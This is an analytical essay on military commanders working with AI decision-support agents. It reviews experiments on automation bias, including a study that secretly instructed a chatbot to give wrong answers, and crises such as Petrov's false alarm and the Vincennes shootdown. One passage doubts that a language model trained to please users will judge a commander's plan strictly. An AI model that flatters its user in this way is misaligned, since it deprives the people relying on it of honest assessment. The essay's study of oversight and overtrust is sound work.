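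The commander now proposes a plan that was not on the list, which is to send a patrol aircraft to photograph the deck and then decide whether to launch the helicopter. The agent calculates that the photographs will take 20 minutes and the flight 35, and the total of 55 minutes is too late. The commander changes the plan and launches both at once, with the helicopter holding out of sight. The photographs will arrive while the helicopter is in the air, and he will still have 15 minutes left when it gets there. The agent had no information about the repair and had not suggested the photographs, while the commander had missed the timing problem.

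With simple approval, the screen would read "Board, 80 percent" above two buttons. The commander could refuse because of the phone call, but his refusal would not change the estimate or produce another plan. An officer with no alternative plan may well approve. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the same commission that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control", according to Military Times. An essay for E-International Relations (2022) argues that a decision is the output of a process, so software that helps choose the information and the options has shaped the result before anyone reaches the button.

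Each round of exchange between commander and agent takes time, and if the commander enters a false rumour, the agent will return a worse estimate. The agent must judge the commander's plan as strictly as its own, and it is doubtful that a language model that has learned to please its users will do this.

There is much less evidence for exchange than for transparency. Mercado's participants chose between two plans and could not add a third. Barnes and colleagues describe a fuller system for base defence. The operator sets an objective, the software chooses vehicles and routes, and the operator then adjusts the plan or picks another. They also report an Israeli experiment in which nine people with combat experience exchanged annotated images with a drone. They found the method workable, but a human operator played the part of the intelligent drone.

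### The automation conundrum

Exchanges with the agent keep the commander engaged with the problem. When the agent is nearly always right, the commander has less and less reason to take part. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, calls this the "automation conundrum". Desclaux summarises it as the more automated and reliable a system is, the less likely people are to supervise it properly.

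In the freighter's headquarters, this could take months. Because the agent merges tracks correctly day after day, the watch officer, who used to check every merge, begins to check one in ten and then only those that the software marks as doubtful. He falls out of the loop, having supervised so passively that he no longer understands the situation well enough to take over. If a data link then fails with half an hour left, he has two hundred unsorted ships to deal with and doesn't know which ones the agent had already ruled out. Desclaux adds that such systems can go very quickly from working well to failing completely, and that taking over leaves the headquarters with only the limited abilities of its operators.

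Those abilities may be weaker than before the headquarters adopted the agent. War on the Rocks' *The Machine Staff* proposes using AI to shrink the part of a headquarters that produces information, since a small staff is easier to disperse and hide, but warns that removing too much expertise could make the headquarters less resilient. If one analyst now supervises the sorting that four used to do, the only backup is that analyst, who is out of practice.

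Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, cites an even stronger version from the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues, who argue that AI can often be most dangerous when it is most reliable because systems that fail more often keep people alert. Whether this is true depends on how fast attention declines. Imagine three agents that each make a thousand recommendations:

| Agent | Wrong recommendations | Share the officer catches | Errors that get through |
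|---|---|---|---|
| Mediocre | 100 | 80% | 20 |
| Good | 40 | 40% | 24 |
| Excellent | 10 | 0% | 10 |

Replacing the mediocre agent with the good one makes the officer and agent together perform worse, even though the good agent makes fewer than half as many mistakes. The excellent agent is the safest of the three even when nobody checks it. Reliability therefore isn't dangerous in itself, and a headquarters that kept a worse agent to keep its officers alert could be making a mistake. However, the table counts every error equally. The ten errors that get past an inattentive officer may do more harm, because he will notice them later and be less able to recover. An enemy who can deliberately cause errors would also change the first column.

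Time pressure and workload make supervision harder even for an attentive officer. Barnes and colleagues explain two measures that researchers use. Neglect time is how long an agent can run without attention, and interaction time is how long it needs when someone attends to it. If each agent runs for eight minutes and then needs two, one officer can look after five of them in turn. If a crisis cuts the eight minutes to two, the same officer can manage only two agents, leaving the other three unsupervised. The calculation also assumes that the agents need help on a predictable schedule, which Barnes and colleagues consider impractical in many combat situations.

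Mysyshyn raised the same problem about people who supervise several systems at once, and she cited Ukraine as a place where AI has cut decision times from hours to minutes. A commander who has an hour can question the agent's estimate and try another plan, but one who has a minute can only say yes or no, even if the software allows questions. His trust then has to rest almost entirely on what he learned about the agent beforehand.

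### Monitoring the commander

Desclaux also wants the machine to monitor the human, as a car does when it detects that its driver is falling asleep or has failed to notice a pedestrian. In a headquarters, wearable sensors and short quizzes on tablets might help the software track an officer's fatigue, stress and attention, and it could adapt its display to the officer's memory or preference for pictures over text. He describes this as exploratory work by US Army laboratories and partnerships between companies and engineering schools in NATO countries.

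Barnes and colleagues describe adaptive systems that do more than adapt the display. They take over certain functions when the operator is overloaded and return them in normal conditions. The operator agrees before the mission on who has precedence and when. In the freighter example, a watch officer might let the agent sort distant fishing boats by itself whenever his workload passes a set level, but keep every decision about the suspect ship for himself.

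Much depends on how often the monitor is right. Suppose officers are overloaded 10 percent of the time, and the monitor detects 90 percent of those periods but also raises a false alarm in 10 percent of normal ones. In a thousand periods, it raises 90 correct alarms and 90 false ones. If an alarm only dims the less important tracks, this may be tolerable. If it moves decisions from the officer to the software, half of those transfers take work from an officer who could have done it and who loses practice as a result.

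Exhaustion is also harder to recognise in a commander than in a driver. Closing eyelids are fairly clear evidence that a driver isn't watching the road, but a commander who stares at the wall for a minute may be exhausted or may be thinking. Desclaux wants machines to recognise hidden intentions and emotions, which goes well beyond detecting sleep. This would also mean keeping a record of when each commander is at his weakest in software that needs constant updating, and Desclaux names the cyber defence of these monitoring programs as a major concern.

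### Tool or subordinate

Calling the agent a "tool" leaves out too much of the work it does. Unlike a pair of binoculars, it chooses which twenty of two hundred ships an officer will look at. Many officers would still object that the agent is a tool and that calling it a teammate is misleading, because the word may encourage people to trust it as they would a comrade. Barnes and colleagues use the language of teams throughout, but they still place the agent under its human supervisor, as a soldier is under a commander.

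Armies already use mission command to work with subordinates they cannot supervise at every step. The commander sets the purpose, the desired outcome and the acceptable risk, and subordinates decide how to get there. This approach grew out of Prussian practice and is now NATO's command philosophy. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, propose extending it to machines. They argue that direct control wastes the speed of autonomous systems and can fail when an enemy disrupts communications, so a machine should act independently within the commander's intent.

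They also review how well each principle carries over to machines, using ratings from an earlier study by Bunker. Intent, orders, shared understanding and initiative get "Yes and No", because machines can follow simple instructions but may misread complex ones. Mutual trust gets a "No", because a commander can become confident in a machine's behaviour but the machine cannot trust the commander in return. Risk acceptance gets a "Yes" because machines can quantify risk. That rating seems too generous, since an agent can calculate a 43 percent chance of boarding an innocent ship, but accepting that risk is the commander's job.

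The comparison is most useful for showing how commanders and subordinates build trust. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), also at the Army Research Laboratory, describe two routine meetings. In a confirmation briefing, subordinates restate the mission and the commander's intent so the commander can correct any misunderstanding before the operation. In a back briefing, they explain in detail how they plan to carry out the mission, including the risks and the resources they need. To show what can happen without such meetings, Madison and colleagues cite the 2003 battle of Nasiriyah in Iraq, where units relied on radio and an American aircraft mistakenly attacked US Marines.

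An agent with a language model can give both briefings fluently, but a good briefing from a lieutenant is stronger evidence. The commander has probably seen her carry out earlier plans, she will be in danger if this one is bad, and the understanding behind her briefing will also guide her in the field. A language model can restate the intent perfectly while a separate module that never processed that restatement ranks the options. The commander would learn more by changing one element of the order, such as the acceptable risk to the crew, and checking whether the ranking changes as it should.

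Soldiers seem to prefer being in charge of the machine. Hepworth and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow, in which US military cadets were more willing to deploy in teams where humans directed robots than in teams where machines directed humans. The study doesn't show which arrangement works better, and it concerns robots that act. A decision-support agent carries out no missions, so the commander mostly delegates to it the choice of what he will see. Mission command offers little guidance on that choice, because an officer who passes down his intent normally already has a picture of the situation.

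### Fit instead of reliability

Pfaff, who directs a research department at the US Army War College, thinks the usual focus on the agent's reliability is wrong for much of this work. That focus suits tasks such as identifying enemy vehicles, where someone can in principle check the answer and retrain the model. It suits plans and predictions of enemy intent much less well, because a plan can fail even if it was the best one available, or succeed even if it rested on a spurious correlation. Pfaff borrows a distinction from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King between puzzles, which have a right answer, such as whether the freighter is carrying mines, and mysteries, which don't, such as what its government will do after a boarding.

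For mysteries he proposes "cognitive fit", a property of the whole arrangement of people, software and procedures. He asks whether the arrangement picks up relevant information and presents it intelligibly, produces plausible explanations that suit the context, and revises its view in response to feedback. Commanders and staff would assess this in every decision cycle and watch for signs that their shared picture is drifting from events. Trust would grow from this continual contact with the world, much as people come to trust their senses.

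Pfaff's idea of fit corrects a weakness in the reliability approach. Scoring an agent in isolation does not show how the analyst's doubt got lost on the way to the minister, and that loss could matter more than a few points of accuracy. But Pfaff does not say how much fit is enough or how to measure it. He compares the standard to a predator, which needs to catch only enough of its prey to survive. A predator that misses one deer can hunt again, whereas the freighter leaves in an hour and a crisis may allow only one or two cycles of feedback. Reliability also remains part of fit, since a system that joins the wrong tracks presents its information badly by Pfaff's own test. His idea is best treated as an addition to reliability, for the parts of a crisis where nobody can score the agent's answers as right or wrong.

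### What happens to the commander's judgment

Working with an agent may weaken a commander's own judgment, even when the two work well together. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, argue that AI gradually erodes what the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz called *coup d'œil*, the ability to grasp a confused situation quickly and as a whole. Commanders develop it by making judgments under uncertainty, so each judgment they leave to the agent is a lost chance to practise. Defence Connect's *From aye, aye to AI* similarly argues that an officer who works out an answer from doctrine has to reconstruct the circumstances and makes the judgment his own, while a language model can give him a yes or no without that work.

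Brittain-Hale and Soldaat blame automation bias, the tendency to follow wrong machine advice, together with two less familiar problems. One is "algorithmic monoculture", in which many headquarters use the same models and may all miss the same thing. If a second headquarters confirms the 80 percent estimate with the same software, the commander has learned very little. The other is "delegated infopolitik", the political choices that designers build into a system where commanders cannot see them. The seemingly technical rule of treating a ship as suspicious after four hours of silence near an arsenal helps determine which countries' ships the navy will stop.

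Their case rests on Clausewitz and general research about automation, not on a comparison of commanders who have used such agents for years with commanders who have not. One could also reasonably reply that commanders have always worked from other people's summaries, and that a general who never sorted radar tracks himself does not lose that skill when software takes over. An agent could even give him more practice by showing him a dozen simulated freighters in an afternoon.

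The reply works less well for junior officers. Today's commander can often tell when a merged track looks wrong because he spent years on watch merging tracks by hand. In Las Vegas, Lieutenant Nguyen could call the machine's plans "about 80% solutions" because she knew enough about planning to see what was missing. A lieutenant who starts her career by approving finished tracks and plans may lack the experience to judge them when she takes command fifteen years later.

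## Experiments on trusting machine advice too much or too little

Researchers can test whether people notice bad advice from a machine by setting them a problem, making some of the advice wrong on purpose and recording who follows it. Most participants so far have been civilians, but 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, took part in one of these experiments in 2025.

### Why the two errors are not opposites

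Automation bias includes both following wrong machine advice, which researchers call an error of commission, and missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, an error of omission. A commander makes an error of commission if he boards an innocent freighter because the agent attributed another ship's six-hour gap to it. He makes an error of omission if the agent leaves the fishing boat carrying the mines off its list of suspects and he never looks beyond the list. Algorithm aversion means rejecting machine advice that is right, or at least better than the alternative.

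An officer who avoids one of these problems may still have the other. Imagine four officers who each receive a hundred right and a hundred wrong recommendations:

| Officer | Right recommendations followed | Wrong recommendations followed |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100 | 100 |
| Rejects everything | 0 | 0 |
| Checks carefully | 90 | 10 |
| Doubts at the wrong moments | 40 | 60 |

A test that counted only wrong recommendations followed would give the best score to the officer who rejects everything. He shows no automation bias, but he also rejects a hundred right recommendations. The careful officer shows little automation bias and little aversion, so low automation bias can occur with high or low aversion. The gap between the two columns is more informative than either column alone because it measures how well an officer tells good advice from bad. It is 80 points for the careful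 officer and zero for the officers who always accept or always reject.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, agree that a lack of automation bias does not imply aversion, but they claim that strong automation bias rules aversion out. That seems wrong, because an officer who trusts the system when it is wrong and doubts it when it is right shows plenty of both.

### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

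Kahn and colleagues recruited their cadets in May 2025 from a compulsory course in international relations. They invited 529, and the 236 who completed the experiment earned a tiny amount of course credit. The comparison group came from Horowitz and Kahn's 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. It consisted of the 702 respondents who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

Each participant saw ten aircraft and had to judge from the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail whether each was friendly or hostile. They had 10 or 7 seconds, with some of these features partly or fully hidden. After a first answer, they received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst in all but roughly one in nine rounds, and could then keep or change their answer.

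Some participants also read on the screen that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training to identify airplanes under these conditions", while others read that its testing and training were still under way. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was correct, so these descriptions gave no information about the adviser's accuracy.

| Percentage of rounds | Cadets | Civilians |
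|---|---|---|
| Changed answer after advice | 6.5 | 11.6 |
| – when the adviser was an AI | 6.5 | 12.1 |
| – when the adviser was a human | 6.1 | 11.1 |
| – when described as well tested | 8.5 | 11.7 |
| – when described as still in testing | 4.6 | 11.4 |
| Followed wrong AI advice (easier rounds) | 3.9 | 9.0 |
| Rejected right AI advice (easier rounds) | 44.4 | 45.1 |

The switching rates here are the ones that Kahn and colleagues break down by type of adviser. The rates in their summary statistics are about twice as high, at 14 percent for cadets and 23 percent for civilians, and they do not explain why the two sets of figures differ. In both sets, civilians changed their answers 1.6 to 1.8 times as often as cadets.

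The last two rows cover only the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture. Both percentages are shares of all rounds with AI advice, right or wrong, which makes the errors look rarer than they were. When the advice was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3 percent of the time and civilians 18.2 percent, according to the researchers' statistical model. The margins of error do not overlap (4.4 to 12.1 percent for cadets, 15.0 to 21.3 for civilians), although the cadets' figure is based on only 20 mistakes.

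The figures for rejecting right advice are much less convincing. Kahn and colleagues conclude from them that aversion was equally common in both groups and far more common than automation bias. They say the analysis covers rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but the numbers don't fit that description. The cadets completed 1,180 easier rounds in total, and about 44 percent of rounds came with AI advice, which would be about 519 rounds. The analysis includes 516. Leaving out the rounds in which the AI and the cadet agreed would have reduced that to about half as many.

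The analysis therefore probably counts cadets as rejecting correct advice when they answered correctly, heard the AI agree and kept their answer. This would explain the surprisingly high count of 229 "rejections". If half of the 516 rounds had correct advice, that count would otherwise mean that the cadets turned down nearly nine out of ten correct recommendations. Kahn and colleagues warn that their measure cannot separate distrust of the adviser from confidence in one's own answer.

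### Training or skill

Kahn and colleagues think their results suggest that military education and exposure to AI help people use it well, though they say they can't prove this. Cadets learn about AI at West Point and can expect to depend on such systems in combat. They were also more sceptical than civilians about AI's accuracy. Among civilians, those who agreed that AI is generally more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 26.6 percentage points, while among cadets those who disagreed were ahead by 6.9 points.

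Cadets were also better at recognising aircraft. In the practice rounds, which had no time limit and hid nothing, they identified 77 percent correctly, while civilians identified 52 percent, barely better than chance with two possible answers. When two people disagree on a yes-or-no question and know nothing else, it makes sense to go with whoever is right more often. A typical civilian should therefore defer to almost any competent adviser, but a typical cadet should defer only to one who is right more than 77 percent of the time. Some of what was counted as automation bias in the experiment may be reasonable self-doubt.

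The difference between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI, which supports their interpretation. However, the practice score is based on only five aircraft, so it moves in steps of 20 points and cannot reliably distinguish skill from luck. Adjusting for it therefore removes only part of the effect of skill.

Another problem is that the civilians took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common. Kahn and colleagues reply that the aircraft task does not depend on knowledge of technology and that the average person's understanding of AI has probably changed little. Yet they also attribute part of the cadets' higher scores for AI background to greater exposure since 2022. If exposure improves people's judgment, some of the cadets' advantage may come from taking the survey later.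 The groups also differed in nationality, and 72 percent of the cadets were men, compared with 43 percent of the civilians. A much better way to measure the effect of AI training would be to give it to half of a West Point class a year before the other half and test both halves in between.

Even if training explains the whole difference, the cadets' results may not apply to commanders. The cadets were 22 or 23 on average, and a wrong answer had no consequences for them. An officer with twenty years' service knows far more about aircraft but may have had less exposure to AI, and it isn't clear which would matter more. Kahn and colleagues call for experiments with non-commissioned officers and officers in mid-career or later.

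Surveys of military personnel mainly record what people think they would accept. According to Kahn and colleagues, work by Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow shows that some military respondents trust AI in theory while holding a "conservative understanding of the appropriate use and oversight of AI". Attitudes can be a poor guide to behaviour. The cadets scored 0.61 on a trust scale from zero to one and the civilians scored 0.59, but the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians did.

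### A little knowledge of AI

Much of the case for AI training is based on the larger survey that the civilians came from. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) gave the same aircraft task to representative samples from seven countries, including the United States, Britain and Japan, and to city dwellers in China and Russia. They found that people with the least AI experience were slightly averse to the algorithm. Automation bias appeared among people with a little more knowledge, then levelled off among those with the most.

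Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. If they are right, an officer who has just taken a one-day introduction to AI could be more likely to follow a bad recommendation than one who hasn't, because the course would have taught him what the system can do but not where it fails.

The survey did not assign anyone to learn about AI, though, so people with more experience may also have differed in education or interest in technology. It was also poor at identifying experts. Only 25 of the 9,000 respondents answered both knowledge questions correctly, so the researchers gave these questions less weight than familiarity and practical experience. Among the cadets three years later, 33 of 236 answered both correctly.

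The later comparison doesn't settle whether the curve exists. Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets had already moved past its dangerous part, since they averaged 0.41 on the AI background scale and the young civilians averaged 0.25. But AI background made no detectable difference in the model of whether participants followed wrong advice. That model tested only for a steady rise or fall, so it could easily have missed a curve that rises and then flattens or falls.

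### Wrong answers from a chatbot

The aircraft experiment gave everyone a short verdict from an adviser. Commanders may soon be more likely to ask a chatbot, which answers in fluent sentences and gives its reasons. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested this kind of advice with 1,372 civilians, at the University of Pennsylvania and online, in three experiments and a small replication.

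The participants solved problems from an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which an obvious answer comes to mind quickly but is wrong. The best-known item in the original test concerns a bat and a ball that cost $1.10 together, with the bat costing a dollar more than the ball. Most people think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Participants could consult OpenAI's GPT-4o chatbot beside each question. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, each with a short explanation.

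In the first experiment, with 359 people, those without the chatbot answered 45.8 percent of the questions correctly. Those with access to it scored 71.0 percent when it was set to be right and 31.5 percent when it was set to be wrong. They consulted it on slightly over half the questions, and when it gave them a wrong answer, they used that answer 79.8 percent of the time. Access also raised average confidence from 65 to 77 percent, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were false.

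Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", adopting the machine's answer with minimal scrutiny. The figure of nearly 80 percent overstates how much the chatbot misled people, because many would have given the same wrong answers anyway. Without a chatbot, people got more than half of the questions wrong. Those with access also chose when to consult it and may have done so on the questions they found hardest. The fall in accuracy from 45.8 to 31.5 percent, still a large loss at 14 points, is a better measure of the harm because Shaw and Nave randomized who had access and when the chatbot was wrong.

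In the second experiment, 228 of the 485 participants had 30 seconds per question. In the third, 238 of the 450 participants could earn money for right answers and learned after each question whether they had been correct. The table shows how often people followed the chatbot after consulting it.

| Condition | Right answer followed | Wrong answer followed | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 92.7% | 79.8% | 12.9 |
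| Second, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 5.7 |
| Second, 30 seconds | 67.4% | 72.3% | −4.9 |
| Third, no reward or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 7.6 |
| Third, reward and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 34.5 |

With reward and feedback, people became much better at rejecting the chatbot's wrong answers without rejecting more of its right ones, so they were not just growing suspicious of it. They still followed it more than half the time when it was wrong. Shaw and Nave introduced reward and feedback together, so it is unclear which helped. A commander in a crisis also rarely learns within a minute whether his last decision was correct.

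### What the time limit did

In the time-limit experiment, the share of people who followed the AI's wrong answers fell from 74.6 percent to 72.3 percent under the 30-second limit, a difference that chance could easily explain. Gupta (2026), in *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI*, an opinion piece in the *Stanford Daily*, reports that the limit "roughly tripled the odds" of surrendering to a faulty AI instead of overriding it. This can give the wrong impression that three times as many people followed the AI.

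The tripling comes from a separate analysis that pools all the experiments and compares how often people adopted the chatbot's answer when it was wrong with how often they rejected it and found the right one. Without time pressure, people adopted the wrong answer about 76 percent of the time and found the right one about 18 percent of the time, odds of roughly four to one. Under time pressure, the figures were 80 and 6 percent, or about thirteen to one. The odds tripled mainly because far fewer people found the right answer, while the share who adopted the wrong one rose by only about four points. In the remaining cases, about 6 percent without time pressure and 14 percent with it, people rejected the chatbot's answer but gave another wrong one. The estimate is very imprecise, with plausible values for the odds ratio ranging from 1.03 to 9.88, where 1 would mean no effect.

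A commander with a minute left may well doubt the agent's 80 percent estimate for the freighter, but he won't learn that the signal gap belongs to another ship unless somebody opens the two track segments and compares the times.

### Learning from the wrong failure

Each answer in these experiments was right or wrong by itself, but in a real operation decisions build on one another and the result is known only after many of them. Parakh and Feigh (2026) studied such decisions in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, with funding from the US Navy's research office. Twenty-six video-game players, aged 18 to 39, acted as commanders in a simulated naval battle. Each had an aircraft carrier to defend, an enemy carrier to attack and five aircraft to divide between the two tasks.

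One AI adviser recommended how many aircraft to send to defend, and another recommended how many to send to attack. The player made a decision once a minute for up to seven minutes, with 30 seconds to decide each time while the fighting continued. Each player completed six games and saw the final score after each one.

The defensive adviser tended to send several aircraft as soon as the enemy appeared. Players did better when they waited and sent them gradually, because each aircraft could fly for only two minutes. The timing of the attack mattered much less. After a bad game, however, many players kept their defensive approach and launched their attack later. Parakh and Feigh suggest that players blamed the loss on too little defence and held aircraft back from the attack, without changing how they used the defending aircraft. Heavy losses also pushed players towards more cautious strategies.

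A player who lost because of bad defensive advice thus tended to correct the part that had done less damage. In the freighter case, the boarding might go badly because the agent merged two tracks. Faced with an innocent crew and an angry government, the commander might blame the module that recommended the helicopter. He would then distrust sound advice about flight times later and keep accepting bad tracks.

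Final scores were also a misleading guide to the advisers' quality. The researchers used poorly trained advisers in the easiest games and fully trained ones in the others. Players generally scored well in the easy games and badly in the hardest ones, so anyone judging the advisers by score could easily have concluded that the worse ones were better. Real crises have the same problem, since a good agent may be involved in more failures if commanders save it for the hardest cases.

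The experiment is small, and Parakh and Feigh inferred whom the players blamed indirectly, from what the players changed. They asked players after every game how much they trusted each adviser but did not analyse the answers. They defined the best strategy as the one that scored highest in these games and did not prove that it was optimal. Half of the players saw each adviser's confidence in its recommendation, but the analysis combines both groups, so it does not show whether this helped.

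When results are hard to interpret, people may judge an adviser by whether it agrees with them. In *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (2025), Smith, Bedoya and colleagues gave 263 civilians without medical training a simulated emergency in which they had to decide which casualties to treat first. The odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as high when the AI made the same choice as the participant. Explanations had the most effect on participants who already agreed with the AI. Since the participants were untrained, the AI's agreement with them was weak evidence that its advice was good. A commander who already suspects the freighter could likewise trust an agent because it shares his suspicion, and find its explanation most persuasive when he most needs to hear counterarguments.

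### Speed, expertise and stated reliability

Only Shaw and Nave compared people who had a time limit with people who did not. Everyone in the aircraft task had a few seconds, and everyone in the naval game had half a minute, so neither experiment can show the effect of time pressure. The evidence that time pressure makes people more obedient to machines is therefore weak. The evidence that it makes their answers less accurate, with or without advice, is stronger. On questions where the chatbot was unavailable, the 30-second limit cut accuracy from 46.9 to 32.6 percent. A fast and accurate agent can make up for some of that loss, which is a good reason to have one in a crisis. Among people who used the chatbot regularly, those under time pressure scored 71.3 percent when it was right, but only 12.1 percent when it was wrong.

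Expertise seems to help, though what counts as expertise differs between the experiments. The cadets recognised more aircraft and followed less bad advice. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who did better on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow wrong answers, and people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow them. Parakh and Feigh's players all had experience of video games, but they still could not tell which of their decisions had lost the battle. Knowledge of the problem itself is probably the most useful kind of expertise, because a person who has it can reach an independent answer to compare with the machine's. Knowing how AI works is a weaker substitute, and if Horowitz and Kahn are right, knowing a little about it may do harm. None of these experiments randomly assigned people to gain expertise, so each of these links could have another cause.

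Stated reliability had the clearest effect on the cadets, who changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser, human or AI, was described as well tested. The young civilians hardly distinguished between the descriptions, although the full sample of 9,000 did. Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' response as a sign of calibrated trust. It was sensible given what the cadets had read, but they were responding to the description, and the adviser described as well tested was wrong just as often. In a headquarters, that description would come from a supplier or a testing office, and an officer with seven seconds to decide cannot check whether the test conditions match the current ones.

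Experiments with advisers that are wrong about half the time also can't show what happens after months of good advice. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. An agent in daily use at a headquarters would be much closer to the consistently accurate kind. The experiments didn't test errors of omission either. The aircraft task gave people no chance to revise an answer when the adviser was silent, and the chatbot always replied. A test for commanders would need an agent that performs well for weeks and then omits one dangerous ship from its list.

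## Five crises that turned on believing or doubting a machine

Researchers running an experiment know when the machine is wrong, but after a real crisis investigators have to work it out from recordings and from witnesses who may want to defend themselves. Some of the evidence also stays secret. The machines in these five crises ranged from a satellite warning system to a chatbot.

| Crisis | What the machine indicated | What the people in charge believed | Time to decide |
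|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet missile warning, 1983 | Five US missiles launched (false) | A false alarm | Minutes |
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | An aircraft climbing (true) | A fighter diving to attack | Under four minutes |
| British Tornado, 2003 | A missile aimed at the battery (false) | The same | About a minute |
| School in Minab, 2026 | Unclear whether software proposed the site | A legitimate target | Unclear, but the site had probably been on target lists for years |
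| Chinese ship, 2026 | Parts for nuclear weapons on board (false) | The same, from what looked like an ordinary intelligence report | Not public |

### Petrov and the five missiles

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, the computers at a Soviet early-warning centre south of Moscow signalled that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, was supposed to pass such a warning up the chain of command, where leaders would have had only minutes to decide whether to retaliate. He correctly judged the alarm false. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off high clouds, and the software had classed it as rocket exhaust.

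Keating (2026) writes in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that Petrov decided not to alert his superiors. Petrov said in later interviews that he did telephone headquarters, but to report a malfunction. Those interviews are the main source for his reasoning. He thought a real American attack would begin with far more than five missiles, and he considered the warning system new and unfinished. Radar operators saw nothing, though missiles might not yet have come over the horizon. The computer, however, rated the alert at its highest level of reliability, and Petrov told the BBC in 2013 that he had never been sure it was false.

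His doubt made sense even if the system seldom made a mistake, because most warnings of an extremely rare event can still be false. Nobody knows the true figures, but suppose that the system raises a false alarm on one night in a thousand, that it never misses a real attack, and that the chance of an attack on any given night is one in 100,000. Over 100,000 nights it would raise about 100 false alarms and one true one, so an alarm would be false about 99 times out of 100.

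Petrov's low trust was therefore well founded, although one correct judgement can't show that his trust was calibrated. If the attack had been real, the same doubt would have used up several of the few minutes his leaders had. He has since become the model for the "human in the loop", the person who must approve any use of force that results from a machine's output. Keating connects this ideal with the 2024 statement in which the United States and China agreed that AI should not have authority to launch nuclear weapons. Petrov had two advantages that a human in the loop may lack. He knew that the warning came from a machine, and he had his own idea of what a real attack would look like.

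### The airliner that the crew saw as a fighter

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an aircraft took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by both airliners and fighters. It was Iran Air 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight to Dubai. The crew took it for an F-14 fighter descending to attack them. About seven minutes after take-off, the cruiser fired two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

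The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that turns radar returns into tracks and displays them to the crew. US officials at first described the aircraft as descending and outside the civil air corridor. The Navy's formal investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's testimony with the ship's data tapes. The tapes showed that the aircraft was inside the corridor, was transmitting a code that civil aircraft use, and was climbing until the missiles hit it.

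Two human errors led the crew to believe the airliner was a fighter. First, an operator briefly read a military identity code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s and attributed it to the airliner. Fogarty's team thought the code had probably come from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because the operator had left his equipment set to the airfield while the airliner flew on. Then a crew member called out falling altitudes while the recorded altitude was rising. The investigators called this "scenario fulfillment", which means unconsciously distorting data to fit what one expects.

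Captain Will Rogers had about three minutes and forty seconds between learning that the aircraft might be a threat and deciding to fire. The ship challenged the aircraft by radio and got no answer, and someone in the control room suggested it might be a commercial flight. Rogers could have asked for a second altitude reading. But the large screens in front of him did not show altitude, and an operator had to compare successive numbers on a small readout to see whether the aircraft was climbing. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, was following the same aircraft and judged it no threat.

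Overtrust in Aegis is hard to find here, because a crew that believed its altitude figures would have had a strong reason to hold fire. Rogers trusted what his crew told him about those figures. Some later accounts put more of the blame on the machine, because Aegis gave the airliner a new track number during the encounter and reassigned the old one to a distant aircraft that was descending. Anyone who typed in the old number would have read correct figures for the wrong plane. If that happened, the system's design misled the crew, but the remedy would still have been a better display rather than less trust.

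### Patriot crews trained to believe the screen

Patriot is the US Army's ground-based system for shooting down missiles and aircraft. It classifies what its radar detects and can recommend targets to a crew. It can also go beyond decision support and engage targets automatically. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft. They hit a British Tornado on 23 March, killing both of its crew, and hit a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing the pilot. Between those dates, the pilot of an American F-16 fired at a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to him.

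The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry examined the first case. The Patriot's computer classified the Tornado as a radar-homing (anti-radiation) missile flying straight at the battery. The crew had about a minute to react. They queried the aircraft electronically but received no friendly reply, probably because the Tornado's identification equipment had failed, and they fired in self-defence.

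The crew had little else to check. The battery's main communications equipment had not arrived, so they had no proper link to a headquarters with a wider picture of the airspace. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered weapons from all over the world and were not adapted to those Iraq was likely to have. The inquiry also criticised the crew's training, which had taught them to react quickly and trust the system but gave them little practice in recognising false alarms. The inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

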